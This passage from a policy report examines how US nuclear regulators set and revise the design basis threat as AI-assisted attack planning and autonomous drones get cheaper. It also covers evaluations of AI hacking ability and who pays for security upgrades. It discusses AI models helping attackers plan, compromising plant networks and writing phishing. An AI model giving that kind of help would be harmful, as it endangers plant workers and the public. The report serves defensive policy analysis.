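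Drones are a plausible example, since the NRC decided in 2019 not to add them to the DBT. If the restricted documents still leave them out, an operator could treat equipment that only a drone can reach as safe from attack. Cyber attack is less of a problem, because the DBT includes it, operators must consider it when they identify target sets, and exempt plants must still follow the computer security rules. The analysis could still be wrong if the hackers described in the restricted documents have less skill than AI now provides.

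If the NRC later added the missing capability to the DBT, the second target set would become achievable and the plant would lose its exemption. The provisions on target sets require operators to track changes to their equipment but set no date or trigger for repeating the analysis when the threat changes. The operator would also have to create a guard force from nothing. Even plants that already had guards needed 18 months to meet a new DBT after September 11. Owners of exempt plants would therefore have a strong reason to oppose any addition to the DBT that would end their exemption.

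Lyman is also concerned about the NRC's capacity. The agency has abolished the Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, whose staff assessed threats for the DBT. Other parts of the NRC can take over that work, but mistakes in assessing threats would matter more under the proposed rule because some plants would have no guards to make up for them.

The NRC could keep most of the benefit of security by design with a narrower exemption. It could fully exempt only plants that would stay below the dose limit whatever attackers destroyed, and require some detection and armed response at plants that would stay below it only if attackers were no more capable than the DBT assumes. Fewer designs would qualify for the full exemption, but those that did would stay below the dose limit even if the NRC had underestimated attackers.

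## How should the threat be revised when attacker capabilities get cheaper quickly?

The 2026 rule changes would make American plants depend more on an accurate DBT. The NRC decides what to include in the DBT through a screening process based mainly on what attackers have already done. That process would be a poor way to assess two capabilities that are getting cheaper, AI-assisted planning and autonomous drones.

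### The NRC's screen, applied again

GAO described two initial tests and gave four examples of further factors. The table applies them using public information. Frequency and availability have separate rows because they support opposite conclusions. The NRC's assessments are secret and may differ.

| Test or factor | AI-assisted planning | Autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|
| Is it already in the DBT? | Probably yes, so the staff would drop it here | No. The public rule mentions no aircraft |
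| Is a foreign military more likely to use it? | No. Anyone can use an AI model | Unclear. Armies use most of them, but rebels in Syria probably used some in 2018 |
| Which groups have used it? | Mostly individuals, in the publicly known cases | Armies, and a few armed groups |
| In which countries? | The United States, among others | Almost all at war |
| How often? | Few known cases | Often in wars, with no confirmed attack in the United States |
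| How easy is it to get? | Very easy | Easy for a drone that flies to set coordinates, harder for one that recognises its target |
| Against what targets? | None guarded like a nuclear plant | Military bases and power stations, mostly in wartime |

AI-assisted planning fails the first test. The 2007 rule already assumes that attackers know enough to find the equipment they need, and the NRC explained that an insider could have told them. That assumption covers a model that only tells outsiders what an employee would know. But a yes-or-no test can't account for how much a model helps with planning. A maintenance worker knows his own systems well, while a model might also compare hundreds of plans or work out how a failure in one system affects another. The staff would need to compare what an AI-assisted group could find out with what the restricted documents assume, and they have no reason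 to do so if they treat the capability as already covered.

The further factors would not help much either, because there is little record to assess. Police said that a man who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while preparing. He acted alone against an unguarded target, so the case counts for the capability on the country factor but against it on the target factor. The number of known cases is also a poor guide to how often attackers use AI, because planning help, unlike a weapon, leaves traces on a suspect's computer or an AI company's servers, if anywhere, rather than at the scene.

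Autonomous drones get further through the screening, and the outcome depends on how much weight the NRC staff give to their use in wars. The NRC discounts wartime weapons because plotters in the United States have more trouble keeping their plans secret and getting supplies. That reasoning still holds for explosives, which somebody must buy or make and then hide, but not for navigation software, which anyone can copy anywhere.

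The test about foreign militaries has a similar flaw. It is useful for removing weapons that only governments can afford, but a war can make a weapon cheap. Armies order drones in huge numbers and pay to improve the software, and manufacturers then sell similar parts to everyone. Heavy military use of a capability can therefore be a sign that other groups will soon have it, yet the NRC's staff may treat that use as a reason to drop it.

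Sightings at American plants cannot establish whether someone is steering a drone. In September 2025, for example, a security supervisor at the Braidwood plant in Illinois saw a drone with flashing lights stay for about ten minutes, according to the NRC's log.

Both capabilities rate high on availability. But none of the factors GAO listed measures how many people a capability replaces, and replacing people is the main way autonomy could make a small group stronger.

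### Ten doublings in 37 months

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability, often 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

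American plants finished their upgrades 37 months after the September 11 attacks. At METR's rate, the time horizon would double about ten times in such a period:

2^(37 / 3.6) ≈ 2^10.3 ≈ 1,200

The table applies the same rate to other intervals that regulators use.

| Interval | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC threat reviews | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Longest gap between reviews in the IAEA guide | 18 | 5 | 32 times |
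| Routine revisions of the British DBT | 36 | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| September 2001 to working upgrades at US plants | 37 | 10.3 | About 1,200 times |

These figures describe software work, not attacks, so they do not mean that attackers become a thousand times more dangerous in three years. Physical obstacles to an attack, such as obtaining explosives and getting through walls, do not become easier to overcome every 3.6 months.

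There are several reasons not to take the last column literally, even for software. Models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Ten more doublings would bring that to about 14 years of full-time work, and no existing test could check tasks that long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not add the same amount of difficulty each time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

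The rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% error would still give between nine and eleven doublings in 37 months, but because growth compounds, the total increase could be anywhere from about 650 times to about 2,700 times. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

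In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) disputes that such trends describe real work. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If ability at real work started lower but grew just as fast, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam found that the gap was growing, which would mean that ability at real work also doubles more slowly. A plant's network is probably closer to messy real work than to a benchmark, so a regulator should not plan around the 3.6-month doubling time. Even if real capabilities doubled only once a year, though, they would grow about eightfold in 37 months.

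### Where the time goes

More frequent reviews seem the natural remedy, but they would save little by themselves. A new capability can appear at any point between two reviews, so on average it waits half the interval for the next one. The average delay before plants are ready is then

delay = T / 2 + D + B

where T is the time between reviews, D is the time the regulator takes to decide, and B is the time operators take to plan, build and hire. After 2001, D was 19 months and B was 18. The first row below combines those figures with the NRC's present annual review, and the others change one part at a time.

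| Arrangement | Wait for review | Decision | Upgrades | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual review, pace of 2001 to 2004 | 6 | 19 | 18 | 43 |
| Review every six months | 3 | 19 | 18 | 40 |
| Annual review, decision in three months | 6 | 3 | 18 | 27 |
| Annual review, decision in three months, upgrades in nine | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |

A quicker decision would save 16 months, compared with three months from doing twice as many reviews. The calculation also assumes that the first review after a capability appears leads to a decision to act, which has rarely happened at the NRC.

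### Noticing a cheaper capability

Fixed review dates make officials consider the threat even when no recent attack has drawn their attention to it. Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of a government assessment of national risks, comes out every year. *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition warned of AI-enhanced cyber attacks on civil nuclear plants. That edition also added cyber attacks on water infrastructure because of reported attacks on the water sector, so an annual review can still be a response to past attacks.

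The main objection to fixed review dates is that officials can hold a review and change nothing. The NRC already reviews the threat every year. Its reviews would be more useful if the commissioners had to vote each year on every capability the staff had identified as newly cheap, and record their reasons. The reasons could stay secret, but a later commission could check whether they still held.

Triggers would start a review as soon as a specified, measurable event occurred. A price trigger might be a drop in the cost of a drone that can carry a certain load without a radio link. An availability trigger might be the release of an open-weight model that matches a closed one the regulator already worries about. A test trigger might be a model taking over a hardened network unaided. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that result in December 2026, so a regulator with such a trigger would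 already have begun a review.

Triggers let officials decide what would change their minds before operators or critics have a stake in the answer, but it is hard to choose a meaningful threshold. If the NRC had tied a review to the number of drone reports, it would probably have begun one in December 2024, when public alarm about drones coincided with the cluster of reports that Moltzen counted.

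False alarms also add up. Suppose a regulator watches 20 capabilities, each with a trigger that has a 10% chance of a false alarm each year. The regulator should expect two false alarms a year, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 88%. A trigger should therefore start an assessment with a short deadline and leave the DBT unchanged until somebody has looked at the evidence.

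The biggest change would be to include a capability in the design basis threat (DBT) once attackers could acquire it, without waiting for them to use it, discuss it or train for it. This is close to the IAEA guide's approach. This change might have brought vehicle bombs into the American DBT before 1994, since the materials were already on sale in the United States.

"Attainable" needs a definition, or it will come to mean "imaginable". A capability could count as attainable if a group no larger or richer than the DBT assumes could acquire it within a year, without a government's help and with a reasonable chance of avoiding discovery. The regulator could test whether a capability qualifies by giving a small team a budget and a deadline.

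A drone that flies to fixed coordinates would pass most of this test, but the attackers would still have to obtain explosives. AI planning help is clearly attainable, so the regulator would have to ask how much better it makes the attackers. The standard therefore works better for equipment than for knowledge. Its main weakness is that attackers may be able to attain any one of several capabilities but not all of them at once. Without the IAEA's requirement that the combination be realistic for one adversary, a regulator could describe an attacker who has every capability on the market.

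### Changing the restricted documents

In the United States, the fastest formal way to revise the threat is to change the restricted documents, which the NRC can do without amending the public rule if the new content fits the rule's wording.

The NRC's design basis threat rule already covers AI-assisted hacking, because its cyber entry is short and general enough to include almost anything a hacker might do. Its coverage of drones is less clear. The rule mentions land and water vehicles but no aircraft, so operators could argue that the NRC needs a new public rule before it can require them to defend against drones. The NRC could avoid that argument by amending the rule once to include drones in general terms, and specifying their number and what they carry in the restricted documents.

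This faster process gives the public no chance to comment, though the industry still can. The NRC also said in 2007 that the restricted documents and other guidance may consider the relative cost of different ways to meet the DBT, although the agency may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. It is hard for outsiders to tell these two uses of cost apart. The NRC could at least publish the date of each revision and the kind of attribute it changed, such as "cyber" or "equipment", since this would give attackers very little information.

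### Needing fewer revisions

A margin in the DBT would prepare plants for a somewhat stronger attacker than the intelligence supports. Engineers similarly build flood walls higher than the highest flood they expect. The IAEA guide allows such a margin, and the Committee to Bridge the Gap asked the NRC for one in 2004.

The main advantage of a margin is that it can help against a capability nobody predicted. A thicker door delays attackers with new tools as well as old ones. But the margin has to be in the right place, since extra armed guards don't stop a hacker. It also runs out quickly where capabilities grow quickly. If a capability doubles every 3.6 months, a defence twice as strong as necessary has no margin left after 3.6 months, and one ten times as strong has none after about a year. A margin therefore suits attributes that change slowly, such as the number of attackers or how long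 they take to get through concrete.

Regulators can measure how much margin a site has beyond the DBT without requiring any. In 2006 GAO reported that the NRC's commissioners had recently approved voluntary exercises against attackers stronger than the DBT, for sites that had clearly won the first two of the three mock attacks in an inspection. Such an exercise could show whether a site fails gradually or all at once as the attackers improve. The NRC now plans the opposite change, limiting how many DBT attributes each exercise uses.

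A second tier would cover threats that the operator is not expected to defeat alone. For each one, the regulator and other agencies would write down what the operator does, which agency does the rest, and how quickly. The NRC already handles air attack roughly this way. For drones, this tier might require operators to install detection equipment and nets, and it might name the police force that would try to disable the drones.

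This would avoid the present choice between putting a capability fully in the DBT and leaving it out. It could also speed up upgrades, because operators would have designs and contracts ready if the threat later moved into the DBT. Such planning has precedents. In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security began reviewing security "outside the fence" of nuclear plants with the NRC and the FBI, and had completed 14 reviews by that December, according to GAO.

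A second tier would be hard to enforce because the NRC cannot make the police buy equipment or practise with it. GAO also noted that force-on-force exercises do not directly test how outside agencies respond; the site only simulates calling them. Without joint exercises and a named agency, the second tier could end up listing threats that nobody has prepared for.

Finally, designers can make a plant's safety depend less on what attackers can do. If a reactor could never release a dangerous dose, its designers would not need to forecast drone prices. Existing reactors will run for decades and cannot be redesigned, but their operators can keep manual controls and separate networks that they might otherwise replace. For new plants, the 2026 proposal weakens the benefit of this approach by also exempting designs that are safe only if the DBT is right.

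No option removes the whole delay. The most useful combination for the United States would probably be an attainability standard with triggers to start an assessment, restricted documents to put the decision into effect, and a second tier that gets operators planning early. Margins and better designs could cover some of what forecasters miss.

### What AI developers and evaluators could provide

Somebody has to run the tests that would trigger a revision. AI developers and independent evaluators already measure how well models hack, and a nuclear regulator could use more of what they know. For each test, the regulator would want to know the cost, the time taken, how much human help the model had, and what made it fail, since failures show which defences still work. Developers could also give early notice of a model that is much better than the last one, and report in general terms how often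 people try to misuse their models to plan attacks on nuclear sites.

A regulator would then have to translate the results into a DBT. Operators could work out how quickly they must respond from the time a model takes to get from an office network to a control system. The regulator could use the model's success rate without expert help to decide whether the restricted documents should still assume that only a specialist could carry out the attack. Without a controlled test of how much AI helps attackers, the translation would depend heavily on judgement.

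Secrecy makes this harder on both sides. Developers cannot see the restricted documents, so they don't know which results would exceed the DBT, and the NRC cannot tell them without revealing what it assumes. Evaluators may also be unwilling to publish the details of a successful attack. Lackner and Kara conclude from their meetings that developers cannot realistically block every misuse, because nuclear sites vary and are surrounded by secrecy.

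People with security clearances could do the testing to avoid this problem. Sandia National Laboratories has already done this kind of work for the NRC on drones. Its staff could give a new model tasks based on the restricted documents and tell the NRC whether the results exceeded what those documents assume. The NRC would not have to show the developer the DBT or obtain the developer's trade secrets. The public would have to trust the result, as it already does with the rest of the DBT.

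Lackner and Kara recommend a standing informal channel between AI developers and nuclear security experts, which would be a much lighter measure. They suggest regular meetings where nobody may attribute remarks to a speaker, perhaps organised by a non-profit with links to both groups. They argue that few people know both fields, so either group working alone is likely to misjudge the other's field. The discussions could cover how AI might improve security as well as how attackers might misuse it.

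They also argue that a fixed checklist cannot keep up with AI, and offer regulators and operators five priorities:

- control sensitive data on the assumption that an attacker can use AI to analyse it
- study physical and computer security together, since a model may find one cause that disables several systems
- strengthen cyber security against attackers who use AI to write code and pursue goals with little supervision
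- check suppliers more carefully, because AI could help an attacker pose as a trusted one
- train staff to recognise AI-written phishing and attempts by chatbots to recruit them

On the first priority, Lackner and Kara say governments may need to discuss how much information about nuclear plants they release. Withholding more licence applications and safety studies would give a model less information to use, but a plant's critics also rely on these documents and sometimes find real problems. Documents that are already public will stay in circulation whatever a regulator does now.

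Informal meetings would cost little and could start immediately. They could not replace a formal process, because unattributable remarks are poor evidence for a regulation and a developer could stop attending when it had bad news. They would be most useful for helping the NRC choose triggers and decide which tests to commission.

### The revision of the IAEA's recommendations

The IAEA is revising its 2011 recommendations on physical protection, known as INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. Many governments base their regulations on them, so changes could affect countries that would never copy the NRC's procedures. The IAEA does not appear to have published a completion date.

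NTI wants the new text to recommend continuous monitoring of threats, prompt warnings to operators, and checks on how operators respond. This would make threat review continuous instead of occasional. NTI also wants governments to pay particular attention to new technologies when they assess changes in the threat, and to consider attacks from a distance that use them.

NTI's proposed minimum threat for power plants and the most sensitive nuclear material includes a well-placed insider working with a modest group of well-trained, well-armed outsiders in more than one team. It also includes cyber attacks, drones and the undemonstrated tactics mentioned earlier. This minimum would help countries with weak intelligence services, since they could use it without proving that a local group had each capability.

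NTI would put the minimum in the IAEA's implementing guides, because the agency can update those faster than its recommendations. The United States similarly has a general rule and more detailed documents, but the IAEA's guides are public, unlike the detailed American documents. NTI's more cautious wording for the recommendations depends on whether adversaries have demonstrated a capability nearby. Distance is a reasonable test for a smuggled weapon but makes little sense for an AI model, which people in any country can download on the day of its release.

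Several of the proposals are about how to tell whether protection is working. NTI wants mock attacks in which the attackers really try to win, run by a unit independent of the one that operates the security system. It also suggests that regulators and operators include judgements about security performance in their annual reports. The NRC's April 2026 overhaul moves away from both ideas, although an operator could still have a separate department run the exercises.

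Outside review is voluntary, and according to NTI, only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities had asked for an IAEA physical protection mission in the previous five years. New recommendations on AI and drones may therefore take a long time to affect plants in the other two thirds, and people outside those countries may not know whether the recommendations have had any effect.

### The case for restraint

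The NRC has a serious argument for revising the threat slowly. There is no limit to the attacks people can imagine, so requiring evidence that real attackers are interested in an attack lets the commissioners limit what plants must prepare for. Without that requirement, they would have to explain why plants are not ready for each new gadget, and the loudest or most inventive critic would have too much influence over what gets included.

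Terrorists attacked no American reactor during the NRC's long delays, which gives this argument some support. This is weak evidence that the delays were safe, because the guards may have deterred attackers even while preparing for the wrong attack. It is better evidence that a capability can be available for many years before anyone uses it against a nuclear plant. Simple attacks on unguarded places remain easier, and AI makes those easier too.

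Frequent changes can also weaken security. Guards have to learn new tactics and weapons, and managers who expect another revision may wait for it before building anything. After 2003, DOE twice replaced its DBT before sites had reached their deadlines for meeting it. If a regulator changed its DBT every time METR published a new estimate, its plants would never finish their upgrades.

These are good reasons to require evidence, but that evidence can be a successful test, a price list or an undercover purchase as well as an attack or a training video. A test, price list or purchase also limits what a regulator must consider.

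Another argument for restraint is that AI also helps defenders. NTI lists spotting unusual activity, monitoring for insider threats and predicting security problems among AI's possible uses. AI can also find flaws in a plant's software before attackers do and check camera images without tiring. If both sides improve at the same rate, the old DBT may still be good enough.

The earlier example of attackers who must get through a wall and a door illustrates the possible benefit. Against the faster team, the site's effectiveness was 0.16, and the guards took 7 minutes to check the camera and get into position. If software checked the picture and saved them one minute, effectiveness would rise to 0.29. If it instead made detection and communication perfectly reliable, up from 90%, effectiveness would rise only to 0.18. Speed matters more here because the guards are already arriving too late. Even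 with both improvements, effectiveness would be about 0.32, roughly half of the 0.61 that the designers expected against the slower team.

Defenders may adopt AI more slowly than attackers. An operator has to test a new system, train people to use it and make sure it does not interfere with safety equipment, while an attacker can try a new model on the day it comes out. Attackers can also choose where to use AI, so a defender has to strengthen protection along every path into the site.

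The stronger reply is that the DBT describes the attacker, and a better defence doesn't change the attacker. The IAEA guide's advice not to drop an adversary because of a site's present defences applies to AI defences too. If the NRC left faster attackers out of the DBT because AI cameras could compensate, no operator would have to buy the cameras. If it included them, operators could use AI to meet the new standard, and some might do so without hiring more guards.

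## Who pays for the upgrades?

American operators pay for their own guards, barriers and computer defences, and recover what they can from their electricity customers. Any addition to the DBT can therefore cost them money. Federal law limits how far the NRC can take that cost into account.

### The bar on weighing cost

A backfit is a change that the NRC requires a licensed plant to make to its equipment, design or procedures. The first backfit rule, from 1970, allowed changes that gave substantial additional protection. Some critics complained that the rule let the NRC leave old plants as they were, while others complained that NRC staff demanded changes without considering need or cost. In 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule that generally required the benefits of a backfit to justify its cost.

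The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the 1985 rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost when ordering a backfit. Judge Abner Mikva wrote the court's opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists, et al., Petitioners v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The court rejected the group's argument but struck down the rule anyway. It held that the Atomic Energy Act creates two levels of protection:

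- The NRC must require whatever is necessary for adequate protection, and may not consider cost when it sets or enforces that level.
- The NRC may also require more than adequate protection. It can consider cost when deciding on these extras, and can even insist that the benefits exceed the costs.

The 1985 rule exempted adequate protection from the cost test. However, the NRC explained that the exemption covered only the enforcement of existing standards, and that any new view of what adequate protection required was subject to the test. Under that reading, the NRC could have recognised a new danger and then declined to act because the remedy was expensive. A regulator faces the same choice when deciding whether to add a newly cheap weapon or tool to the DBT.

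The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld the new version, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). The current text, in eCFR's *Backfitting*, exempts a change from the cost test if the change is necessary for adequate protection or if the NRC is "defining or redefining" what counts as adequate. The NRC relied on the second exemption for its 2007 DBT rule.

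The NRC still has to document its reasons for using an exemption, although in an emergency it can do so afterwards. One commenter on the draft of that rule argued that every future change to the restricted documents would need its own backfit analysis. The NRC agreed only that changes prompted by a new threat would need a documented evaluation. It could therefore add drones to the restricted documents without showing that the benefits exceed the costs, as long as it explained why adequate protection required the change.

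If the NRC instead treated drone defences as an extra, it would have to show that they substantially increased protection and were worth the money. Suppose nets and detectors cost a plant $1 million a year, and a large release of radiation would cost $100 billion, roughly half of what Japan's government estimated in 2016 for the Fukushima accident. The equipment would be worth buying if it reduced the annual chance of such a release by more than 1 in 100,000. Nobody has the data to tell whether it would, so the NRC would have to rely on judgement, as it did when it approved the 1994 vehicle barriers. Classifying a defence as an extra therefore lets opponents dispute whether it is worth the cost.

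### Where cost still enters

An operator can normally choose the cheapest way to meet the DBT. If the NRC prescribes a method, the agency can consider cost as long as the method gives adequate protection. For example, it could legally require a net rather than a concrete roof because the net is cheaper, if both would stop the drones in the DBT. But it could not legally decide to leave those drones out of the DBT on the grounds that nets are expensive.

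Cost could also influence the commissioners' judgement of what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop. The NRC has declined to write detailed criteria for that judgement. A written criterion based on cost would invite a lawsuit under the 1987 ruling, while a vague standard is harder to challenge.

### What security has cost

The best-known figure for the upgrades after September 11 comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, which told GAO that operators had spent over $1.2 billion on security enhancements at all 65 sites by early 2006. That is about $18 million per site, or roughly $30 million in 2026 prices. The total covers all enhancements since the attacks, including those the NRC ordered before it revised the DBT. It may also include some voluntary spending, since one site GAO visited had added electronic detection equipment at its outer perimeter,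 which the NRC did not require.

The $1.2 billion comes to about 40 cents per megawatt-hour of electricity that American reactors generated in those years. A household that got all its power from reactors would have paid about $4 a year. This is a small amount for a customer, but it covered only one round of upgrades. If cheaper attacks made a similar round necessary every three years, each site would spend about $6 million a year at the old prices.

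Neither the NRC nor the industry appears to publish a current figure for annual security spending per plant. A rough estimate can start from the NRC's 2007 figures for a federal guard force, which were more than 7,000 people and perhaps over $1 billion a year (about $15 million per site). A private force of 7,000 would average about 108 guards per site. If each guard costs $150,000 a year, including benefits, training and equipment, the total is about $16 million per site, or a little over $1 per megawatt-hour at a typical plant today. The actual cost could easily be a third higher or lower.

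DOE's costs are harder to compare, because its sites' early budget requests for meeting the 2003 DBT were a poor guide to the final cost. One large project, a fortified store for highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, opened in 2010 and cost $549 million by DOE's account, though DOE also needed it to replace ageing buildings. The branch of DOE that runs the weapons sites now spends about $1 billion a year on their physical security.

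### What the 2026 proposal would save

The NRC estimates that its proposed security rule would save a net $561 million over 30 years if future savings are discounted at 7% a year, or $1.01 billion at 3%. A dollar saved in year 30 counts as 13 cents at 7% and 41 cents at 3%. Nearly all the savings would go to the industry. The NRC would save only $3.4 million to $6.7 million, and most of that should eventually reach operators too, because their fees fund most of its budget.

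The savings are $45 million to $52 million a year. Across about 55 power plant sites, that is less than $1 million per site, or about the cost of six guards at the rate assumed above. The savings from security alone would be smaller, because the total includes changes to drug testing and fatigue rules, which account for about 60% of the paperwork hours that the NRC expects the proposal to save.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the proposal's clear objective was "simply to save reactor owners money" by letting them cut security staff and programmes. The NRC said it aimed to reduce unnecessary burden "while maintaining strong security protections". The modest average saving suggests that the NRC does not expect existing plants to dismiss many guards. An owner who could rely entirely on the police would save much more.

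The NRC's total includes money saved by the industry and the agency but excludes the cost of any increase in the risk of attack. If a large release would cost $100 billion, the rule's annual savings would be canceled by an increase of about 1 in 2,200 in the yearly chance of a release across all American plants combined. The NRC would answer that protection remains adequate, so it doesn't need to estimate that cost. The 1987 ruling requires it to reach that conclusion without considering the savings. The public can't check whether the NRC complied, because a presidential order to reduce burdens prompted the rule.

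The NRC invited comments on these estimates, and in July it extended the comment period (*Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). The proposal would also tighten some requirements. For example, some reactor operators might have to change how they protect nuclear material stored outside the main protected area. The NRC classifies this change as a backfit and justifies it as necessary for adequate protection, so no cost test applies.

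### Customers, shareholders and taxpayers

In states such as Florida and Georgia, a public commission sets the price a utility can charge. The utility can usually recover its reasonable costs from customers, including the cost of complying with NRC rules. After September 11, for example, Florida's commission let Florida Power & Light, which runs Turkey Point, recover extra security costs through a charge on bills. Regulated utilities also earn a return on investments in equipment but usually not on wages, which gives them a reason to prefer barriers and cameras to guards.

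In competitive markets, such as those in Pennsylvania and Illinois, a reactor sells electricity at a price that often depends on the cost of running gas plants. If the NRC requires more guards, the reactor's owner cannot raise the price to cover them, so shareholders pay. If a plant is barely profitable, a large new requirement could help close it, and its customers would then pay whatever the replacement electricity costs. A federal tax credit for existing reactors runs until 2032, but its size depends on a plant's revenue, not its costs, so it would not cover a new security requirement.

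Taxpayers pay for security at DOE sites, where it competes with weapons work and clean-up for funding. DOE can reduce the cost by keeping dangerous material in fewer places. By 2012 it had moved most of the weapons-usable material out of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, partly to save on security. Civil operators cannot cut costs this way at a running reactor.

In Britain, operators pay for the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, even though it is a police force and the government sets the DBT. EDF pays for the officers at its power stations, while taxpayers fund most of the work at Sellafield, a publicly owned site that stores plutonium. In France, EDF reimburses the state for the gendarmes at its plants, but the state has owned all of EDF since 2023, so it bears much of the cost. The United States could likewise give the police a larger role at nuclear plants and still charge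 operators for it.

### Why small reactors feel guard costs most

The number of guards a plant needs depends mainly on the attackers it must defeat and the layout of the site. The number of attackers does not fall in proportion to the amount of electricity the plant produces.

Current rules for existing plants require at least ten armed responders at all times. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays, illness and training, so ten posts need about 50 guards. At $150,000 each, they cost $7.5 million a year. The table shows that cost per unit of output for plants that run 90% of the time.

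| Plant output | Guard cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts (one large reactor) | $0.95 |
| 300 megawatts (one small reactor) | $3.20 |
| 50 megawatts (one very small reactor) | $19 |
| 5 megawatts (a microreactor) | $190 |

Wholesale electricity in the United States often sells for about $50 per megawatt-hour. A large reactor's revenue would easily cover these guards, but the microreactor's guards alone would cost almost four times what its electricity would earn at that price. Twelve 50-megawatt reactors at one site could share the guards for about $1.60 per megawatt-hour, but that would not help a remote town or mine that needs only one reactor.

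Developers of small reactors therefore have a reasonable case for security requirements that reflect how much harm an attack could do, since a small reactor also contains less radioactive material. The NRC's licensing framework for new reactors, finalised in March 2026, already gives them a more flexible security objective, and the June proposal would go further by removing the ten-responder minimum. But whether a particular small reactor is safe without guards depends on how much radiation an attack could release, not on the lower cost.

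### Paying for drone and cyber defences

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. This principle is also useful for deliberate attacks, although attackers can switch targets when one becomes harder to hit. Another common principle is that those who benefit from protection should pay for it. The two principles often give different answers about who should pay for defenses against drones and hacking.

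#### Operators

Only the operator can put nets over a plant's equipment or keep its reactor controls separate from its office network, so it can provide these defences more cheaply than anyone else. The owner benefits because the plant keeps running, and the neighbours benefit from a lower risk of a radioactive release. Operators already have to pay for cyber defences under the NRC's 2009 rule, but not for drone defences, because the NRC has not publicly added drones to the design basis threat.

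A nuclear operator would pay for only part of the damage from a large radioactive release. The Price-Anderson Act limits the industry's liability for one accident to about $16 billion, which comes from insurance and payments by all reactor owners. An operator therefore has less reason than society does to spend voluntarily on preventing a $100 billion disaster, which is a good argument for making the defences compulsory.

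The NRC's revised cybersecurity guide, which accompanies the 2026 proposal, would drop about 19% of the recommended controls to focus on safety and security rather than general good computing practice. This would save operators money, and some of the controls may well be unnecessary. But the cuts would come as AI is making it cheaper for attackers to search for whatever weaknesses remain.

#### Public grants

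Grants are a good way to fund defences that only the police can legally use, such as equipment to disable drones. In 2025 Congress provided $500 million for state and local governments to detect and counter drones. The first $250 million went to the 11 states hosting World Cup matches in 2026 and to the Washington area. Police with this equipment can protect a stadium one week and a power plant the next, so the public benefits more than any one operator.

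Grants have paid for security near nuclear plants before. From 2005, the Department of Homeland Security funded local police to improve security around important sites, including reactors. The programme ended after a few years, which illustrates the main weakness of grants, that equipment needs trained staff and repairs long after the money has gone.

A 2021 law set aside $1 billion over four years for state and local governments' cyber security, and $250 million for cyber security at rural, municipal and other small electric utilities. These programmes help organisations that could not otherwise afford good defences. Most reactors belong to large companies, which have a weaker claim on public money.

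#### Shared regional defence

Suppose a regional radar system costs $20 million a year and covers 40 important sites, each of which would otherwise pay $2 million a year for its own. Sharing reduces the cost to $500,000 per site. But an owner who refuses to contribute still gets the protection, so a voluntary scheme would probably collect too little. The government would have to make the payments compulsory or fund the radar through taxes.

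In 2007, the NRC opposed federal guards at nuclear plants, arguing that society should allocate security resources according to relative risk and that treating nuclear sites separately from other infrastructure would fragment the analysis. This argument is stronger for drone defense than for guards, because a regional radar protects many sites while a guard protects only one.

In October 2025, the European Commission proposed a European Drone Defence Initiative, which would link detection and interception across member states. The United States has no comparable scheme for civilian sites, but it has funded other shared services through compulsory charges. Airline passengers pay $5.60 per one-way trip to help fund airport security. Until 2014, nuclear operators paid $1 per megawatt-hour into a federal fund for disposing of spent fuel. A charge of $0.10 per megawatt-hour would now raise about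 $78 million a year, or about $1.4 million per nuclear site.

Shared cyber defence already exists on a modest scale. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center warns North American power companies about threats, and electricity customers ultimately provide most of its funding through charges. Sharing a warning costs almost nothing once someone has found a flaw. Such warnings are most useful when the flaw is in a product that many operators use, though each operator still has to fix its own systems.

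#### Charges on drone and AI makers

A manufacturer can sometimes reduce risk more cheaply than thousands of potential targets can. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, used to program them not to fly near many airports and nuclear plants. In January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can ignore. Restoring the blocks would cost little and stop careless hobbyists, but it would do much less against attackers who can build a drone or change its software.

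AI developers can make their hosted models refuse to help with attacks, which protects every operator at once, but they cannot do this reliably for open-weight models.

A charge on drone or AI companies would raise money, but would not reduce risk unless companies with safer products paid less. It would also fall mostly on lawful users, such as farmers and office workers, who gain no more from protecting a power plant than anyone else. People can download open-weight models for free, so a tax on sales would miss some of the models that concern regulators most.

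No government appears to have enacted such a charge to pay for protecting critical facilities. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested taxing AI companies' revenue, but his purpose was to share the economic gains from AI with the public. Some AI companies fund defensive work voluntarily. In 2023, for example, OpenAI began a $1 million cyber security grant programme, probably less than a tenth of what a single nuclear site spends on guards each year.

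## What protects critical facilities that have no design basis threat?

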